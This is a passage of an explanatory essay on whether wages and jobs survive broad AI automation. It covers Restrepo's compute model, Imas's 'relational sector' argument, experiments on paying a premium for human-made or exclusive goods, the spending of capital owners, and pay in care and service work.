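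**Growing compute.** Computers may not keep improving as quickly as they have. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. For language models, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. General-purpose AI may become cheaper than people sooner than that, because developers can spread the cost of one system across many tasks.

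A shortage of compute would delay the outcome in Restrepo's model and keep human work valuable for longer. A shortage of something that people and machines both need would be worse for workers. Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals, earning 10 percent of income, to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor was no longer scarce, even though some tasks always needed people. The fixed supply of minerals limited how much useful capital the economy could build, so automation eventually outpaced the growth of capital.

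**Robots for physical work.** Restrepo assumes that AI can control whatever machines a job requires, and treats the energy they use as part of compute. Current robots are far from this. If AI could do all office work but not nursing or plumbing, the economy would look more like Bastani and colleagues' model, which has essential tasks that only people can do.

That would probably keep people in work, but it wouldn't guarantee good wages. Korinek and Suh's condition applies here too. If AI took over office work quickly, millions of people might move into physical jobs before the economy had built enough equipment and buildings for them to work with. Pay could fall even while robots were still poor at those jobs. People who couldn't do physical jobs, for example because of age or disability, might find no work.

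Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good AI, but Restrepo doubts that the patient still would if the AI matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. In the model, such a preference means that replacing the therapist takes more compute, which raises the upper limit on the therapist's pay but doesn't remove it.

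Thompson and colleagues doubt that AI could replace people in all work. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human and find the sport hard, and no amount of compute would change that. They point out that the economy could still grow without automating sports. They also object that assuming constant returns rules out the income effect on spending.

Korinek and Suh consider jobs that society reserves for people even when machines could do them, such as judge and priest. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce and let wages grow even if machines could do every job. They note that the restriction might not last if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones. If buyers would accept no AI substitute for some work at any price, Restrepo's ceiling on wages would not apply to that work, and its pay could rise with what buyers were willing to spend.

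## Evidence on whether people will keep paying for human service

Whether wages for any work can exceed Restrepo's ceiling depends on how much extra people will pay for a human to do it. Economists have begun to test this, with mixed results. Most of the evidence comes from art, stories and games, but sectors such as health care and education would have to employ most people.

### Imas's relational sector

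Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues that the forces that moved workers off farms and out of factories will move them again. He expects many to end up in what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them. His examples include nursing, teaching, therapy, child care, hospitality and live performance.

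The argument depends on income effects, which Comin and colleagues consider the main cause of the earlier shift. Imas expects people to spend a larger share of their money on relational services as AI makes standardized products cheap and incomes rise. The Baumol effect would increase that share further if those services stayed harder to automate.

Baldwin's explanation of service jobs depends on computers being unable to think, but Imas's argument doesn't. Even if AI diagnosed cancer better than any doctor, patients might still want to hear the news from a person. Human providers would be scarce, and better AI reasoning can't make them less so.

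Imas used doctors as an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI could take over a doctor's insurance forms and phone calls to drug companies, and eventually the diagnosis itself. The job would belong to the relational sector if patients would still pay more for a human to explain the diagnosis and support them.

Imas cites Starbucks as a business that has already learned this. The company automated more of its coffee-making to improve thin profit margins, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. This evidence is weak because it is one company's account of its own strategy, and ceramic cups and better seats don't require more baristas.

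Imas argues only that labor's share of income won't shrink to zero, not that it will stay at its current level, and he expects a lot of income to go to land, energy and computing as well. He also thinks the argument works best for rich countries. Poorer countries that export standardized products could lose that business without having enough rich customers at home to support a large relational sector.

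### Experiments on exclusivity

Demand for human service would eventually stop growing if people could get their fill of it, as they did of cotton cloth. Imas thinks this is unlikely because part of what people want is to have something that others want and can't get. That desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with other people.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) used real purchases to test whether people will pay more for something when others are barred from buying it. In one experiment, 118 people took part in groups of four, six or eight, with a custom T-shirt for sale. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying. Everyone still allowed to buy wrote down the most they would pay, and bought the shirt if a randomly drawn price was lower, so they had no reason to misstate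 its value to them. The median amount they would pay was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people couldn't.

In another experiment, researchers offered 100 people online a print of a painting that one of the team had made. The median participant was willing to pay $4 if everyone could buy a print, and $6 if only 60 randomly chosen people could. That is an increase of 50 percent, though Imas's essay describes it as nearly a doubling.

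A third experiment, with 446 people, suggests that bidders were responding to other people's disappointment and not only to scarcity. The prospect of excluding more people raised bids when participants knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, but not when the others wanted it less. In the first case, about half the participants raised their bids and a fifth lowered them.

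None of these experiments compared human work with machine work, but a later one by Imas and Graelin Mandel did. People bid real money for art prints after reading how far AI had been involved in making them. Being one of a kind, rather than one of many copies, added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints but only 21 percent to that of AI-generated ones. Imas and Mandel think people see AI art as endlessly reproducible, however few copies exist. Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints, which doesn't match the 21 percent in his essay, but in both accounts human art gains more from being exclusive.

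### Can art prints stand for nursing and teaching?

A desire for exclusivity seems a poor basis for mass employment. Some parents pay more for a school because it turns other children away, but few patients want a nurse more because other patients don't have one. Exclusivity can also limit the number of jobs, since a business that earns more by serving fewer people may not need more staff. In the experiment with 100 people, a seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to supply would have made more profit by turning away 40 percent of potential customers.

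The print experiment could overstate or understate the demand for human nurses, because art and nursing differ in other ways too. Much of a print's value can lie in who made it, whereas patients mainly want to get well. Insurers and governments also pay for much of health care and education, and they might refuse to pay extra for a human if AI got the same results. On the other hand, a frightened patient may badly want a nurse in the room, while someone who buys a print may never meet the artist.

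Imas told Patel it would help if researchers asked people how much they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and how much for the same service with a person doing one of the tasks. He said economists don't have this data, even for deciding which jobs count as relational.

Preferences may also change. A child who grows up with a good AI tutor may see no reason to pay for a human one. Imas suggests that evolution could preserve the preference for people, because those who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. But evolution would take many generations, too long to help anyone whose job is at risk now.

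### Do people pay more when they know a human made something?

People usually say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which researchers showed people the same work with different labels. People liked a painting less when it was labeled as AI-made, and rated it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. In one study, they did so even though they said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. Researchers have found similar effects for music and the credibility of news headlines.

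People's stated views of a work can differ from what they will pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 people, who assessed a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. According to the researchers' own account in Stuff (2025), almost 40 percent of participants said afterward that they would have paid less for the story if AI had written it. But their actual choices showed no such preference, and they spent as long reading the story when it was labeled as AI-written.

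*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general preference for human-made products. The researchers set up a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers started with a basic game, such as a simple version of Tetris, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same coding agent and had no chance to test the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play the new version for at least a minute instead of the basic one.

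In the first of three studies, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Buyers valued games by professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators more than the amateurs' but less than the AI's. Amateurs had expected to beat the AI by 9 cents, and professionals had expected to beat it by 17 cents.

Conlon and Schwardmann also told some buyers who had designed each game and left the others to guess. If people valued human involvement for its own sake, the AI games' lead should have been smaller among buyers who were told. It was 6.0 cents among those buyers and 6.8 cents among the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The buyers who had to guess couldn't tell the games apart, since on average they gave AI games a 59 percent chance of being human-designed and human games a 58 percent chance. Telling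 buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

These results weaken the case that a "human-made" label will protect ordinary creative jobs. They also suggest that AI could take over work people enjoy, since 87.5 percent of the designers in the first study at least moderately enjoyed the task. But the experiment provides little evidence about therapy or child care. Buyers played for about a minute and never met the designer, and AI had written the code for every game, so the human contribution may have seemed small. The researchers also did not present any game as exclusive, the condition in which Imas and Mandel found the largest advantage for human art. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that people might pay more for human work if they knew the person who made it, and that their results may not extend to star musicians or authors.

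### What richer households buy

Imas also compares what richer and poorer households buy. In the government's 2022 Consumer Expenditure Survey, the fifth of households with the highest incomes spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the fifth with the lowest. Imas reports that the ratios were much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education, so these took up a larger share of the richer households' budgets than of the poorer households'.

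The economist Joachim Hubmer found a similar pattern across all consumer spending. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce. As a country grows richer, this should increase demand for workers. But Hubmer also found that technology has worked against this effect by reducing labor's share of income.

This evidence fits Imas's argument, but it can't show why rich people buy these things. A family may pay high college tuition because it wants the degree, and a restaurant bill covers rent and ingredients as well as the waiter. Machines also couldn't provide many labor-intensive services when the surveys took place. If a machine could cook and serve the same meal at half the price, some of these customers might choose it.

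The same problem affects Imas's estimate of the sector's size. He puts employment in these broad categories at nearly 50 million, which would be almost a third of US payroll jobs. But the categories include hospital billing clerks and restaurant dishwashers, whom customers rarely meet. The part of the sector where customers are paying for a human could be much smaller.

### New machine-made products

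Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, doubts that today's spending is a good guide to future spending. In the interview with Patel, he imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia trying to predict what people would buy once machines had made everything plentiful. The economist knows about horses, yogurt, yurts and singers. Because people can use only so many horses and eat only so much yogurt, the economist might expect them to spend nearly all their extra money on singers.

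The forecast would have been wrong because people invented so many other things to buy. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending, even though people are far richer. Trammell expects AI to speed up the invention of new products, and people could keep spending their money on those. Today's rich may buy human services partly because nobody has yet invented machine-made products they would like better.

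Trammell thinks the opposite could also happen, because producing more of something doesn't always increase spending on it. If machine output grew a hundredfold but its price fell to one two-hundredth, spending on it would halve, and human services could take a larger share. Patel gives the example of computing. The number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold, yet the economist Chad Jones found that computing's share of the economy has been falling. But Patel adds that a leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, costs more to rent than it did three years ago because better AI models have created more valuable uses for it, which is the kind of new demand Trammell has in mind.

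Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. Education, care and hospitality are much larger than live performance, and once AI does the routine parts of these services, he expects people to pay mainly for human contact. He adds that today's rich still spend heavily on human service even though, unlike the medieval rich, they can choose from a huge range of machine-made products. Trammell answers that this doesn't address his concern, which is about products that don't exist yet.

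Imas is right that employment in education and health care has grown despite many new products. But no machine could do most of that work at the time, so we can't tell from this growth how many customers wanted a human rather than just medical treatment or a diploma.

The decline of craft work raises a similar doubt. Factories took most of the market from tailors and furniture makers, even though some customers must have valued knowing the person who made their clothes. Imas argues that most households were too poor to pay extra once a cheap shirt or chair met the basic need, and he expects richer people to return to human-made goods. Some have, but most Americans still wear factory-made clothes even though they are much richer than their ancestors.

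### An economy that doesn't need human customers or workers

Patel's main objection is that money can leave the human part of the economy without coming back. A barista paid by human customers will spend some of that pay on machine-made goods. If machines also build the factories and do the research behind those goods, none of that money pays another worker. It returns to workers only if the machines' owners buy human services with it.

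A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the owners. Suppose that people do nothing except provide human services, and that all other spending goes to the owners of machines. Then:

labor share = owners' rate ÷ (1 − workers' rate + owners' rate)

Each "rate" is the fraction of a group's income that it spends on human services. If workers spend half their income on these services and owners spend 10 percent, labor's share of income is 17 percent. If owners spend only 1 percent, labor's share falls to 2 percent. Total wages could still rise if the economy grew enough, but 2 percent would not be the "substantial" share Imas expects.

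Patel thinks owners could spend very little. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but most of his wealth is Meta stock, and he would rather have the company build data centers than pay out more money for him to spend. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most, so in the long run they could own nearly everything. In the past, the heirs of such people often squandered the money, or their foundations gave it away. Longer lives or better ways of preserving a fortune could make this less common.

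Imas replies that rich people usually want to be admired, which is why past industrialists built libraries. He also expects the rich to spend more if the return on new machines falls. But when Patel and Trammell point out that a few exceptions could come to dominate the economy, Imas says he has no answer.

Even owners who love human service could employ only a limited number of people to serve them in person. A week has 168 hours, so an owner would need only about four full-time workers to have one person's undivided attention day and night. Owners could employ more people by buying handmade goods or having several people attend them at once, but a small number of owners would still struggle to employ a whole country.

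Imas told Patel that the economy could shrink if displaced workers had no money and owners already had everything they wanted, but that this is improbable because owners would also have to stop investing. This is a good reason to expect output to keep growing, but a weaker reason to expect jobs to last, because money that owners invest in automated factories may not pay anyone for human service.

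Demand for human service would be much stronger if ordinary households shared in the income from machines. Autor told Gardels that giving everyone an ownership stake would hedge against a fall in the value of their work, which is all most people have to sell. Such stakes could also help keep people in work, since a family with investment income could afford to hire a tutor or a home aide.

### What the jobs would pay

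Many of the jobs Imas expects to last are poorly paid today. The median home health or personal care aide earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025. Gardels, setting out Autor's view, says pay will stay low for workers such as care home orderlies, child care workers and food service workers, however valuable their work is to society. AI can't easily automate these jobs or make the people in them more productive. Many people could do the work, and competition among them would push pay down further.

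Pay could fall a lot if many displaced workers entered an occupation at once. Suppose families in a town spend enough to pay 100 child care workers $20 an hour. If 50 more people enter the occupation and families spend no more than before, average pay falls to $13.33. Families would have to spend 50% more to keep pay at $20. Richer families might do that, but the displaced workers' own families would probably cut back.

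Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion about pay. He argues that some human skills, such as a teacher's ability to notice that a student has stopped listening, come from living through situations and can't be learned from training data. In his model, AI makes other work cheaper and spending shifts toward tasks that need these skills. The supply of people who have them is limited, so their wages rise. Their wages can even overtake those for ordinary cognitive skill if the tasks that only people can still do rely heavily enough on personal experience.

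Wong also scored 746 occupations on how much they involve caring for, persuading and working with other people. Nurses, elementary school teachers and general managers score high on both this measure and exposure to AI. Office clerks, bookkeepers and paralegals are also highly exposed to AI but score low on this measure. AI might therefore relieve nurses of paperwork but leave clerks with little to do.

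The prediction of rising wages depends on Wong's assumption that AI can never make up for its lack of lived experience. He doesn't test this. An AI tutor that has never been bored might still learn to spot a bored student from recordings of thousands of lessons.

Autor and Wong may both be right, but about different workers. Nurses and therapists need years of training, so displaced office workers couldn't quickly compete with them. Becoming a home aide or a waiter takes much less time, so pay in those jobs could fall soon after office jobs disappeared. Training would protect nurses and therapists less over time, because many displaced office workers already have a degree and good social skills and could retrain.

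IKEA offers a more hopeful example. According to Wong, the company introduced a chatbot that came to handle about 47 percent of customer inquiries, and retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote interior design consultants. Their new service brought in about €1.3 billion. The displaced workers got the new jobs, which former factory workers seldom did. But this required an employer that could sell a new service to its existing customers, and AI may eventually give good design advice too.

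Imas shares some of the worry about pay. He told Patel that one of the worst outcomes would be a slow drift into lower-paid work, as happened to telephone operators. Governments acted quickly during the pandemic because unemployment jumped. If office workers gradually became waiters and care aides, unemployment might hardly rise, and governments might do little to help them.
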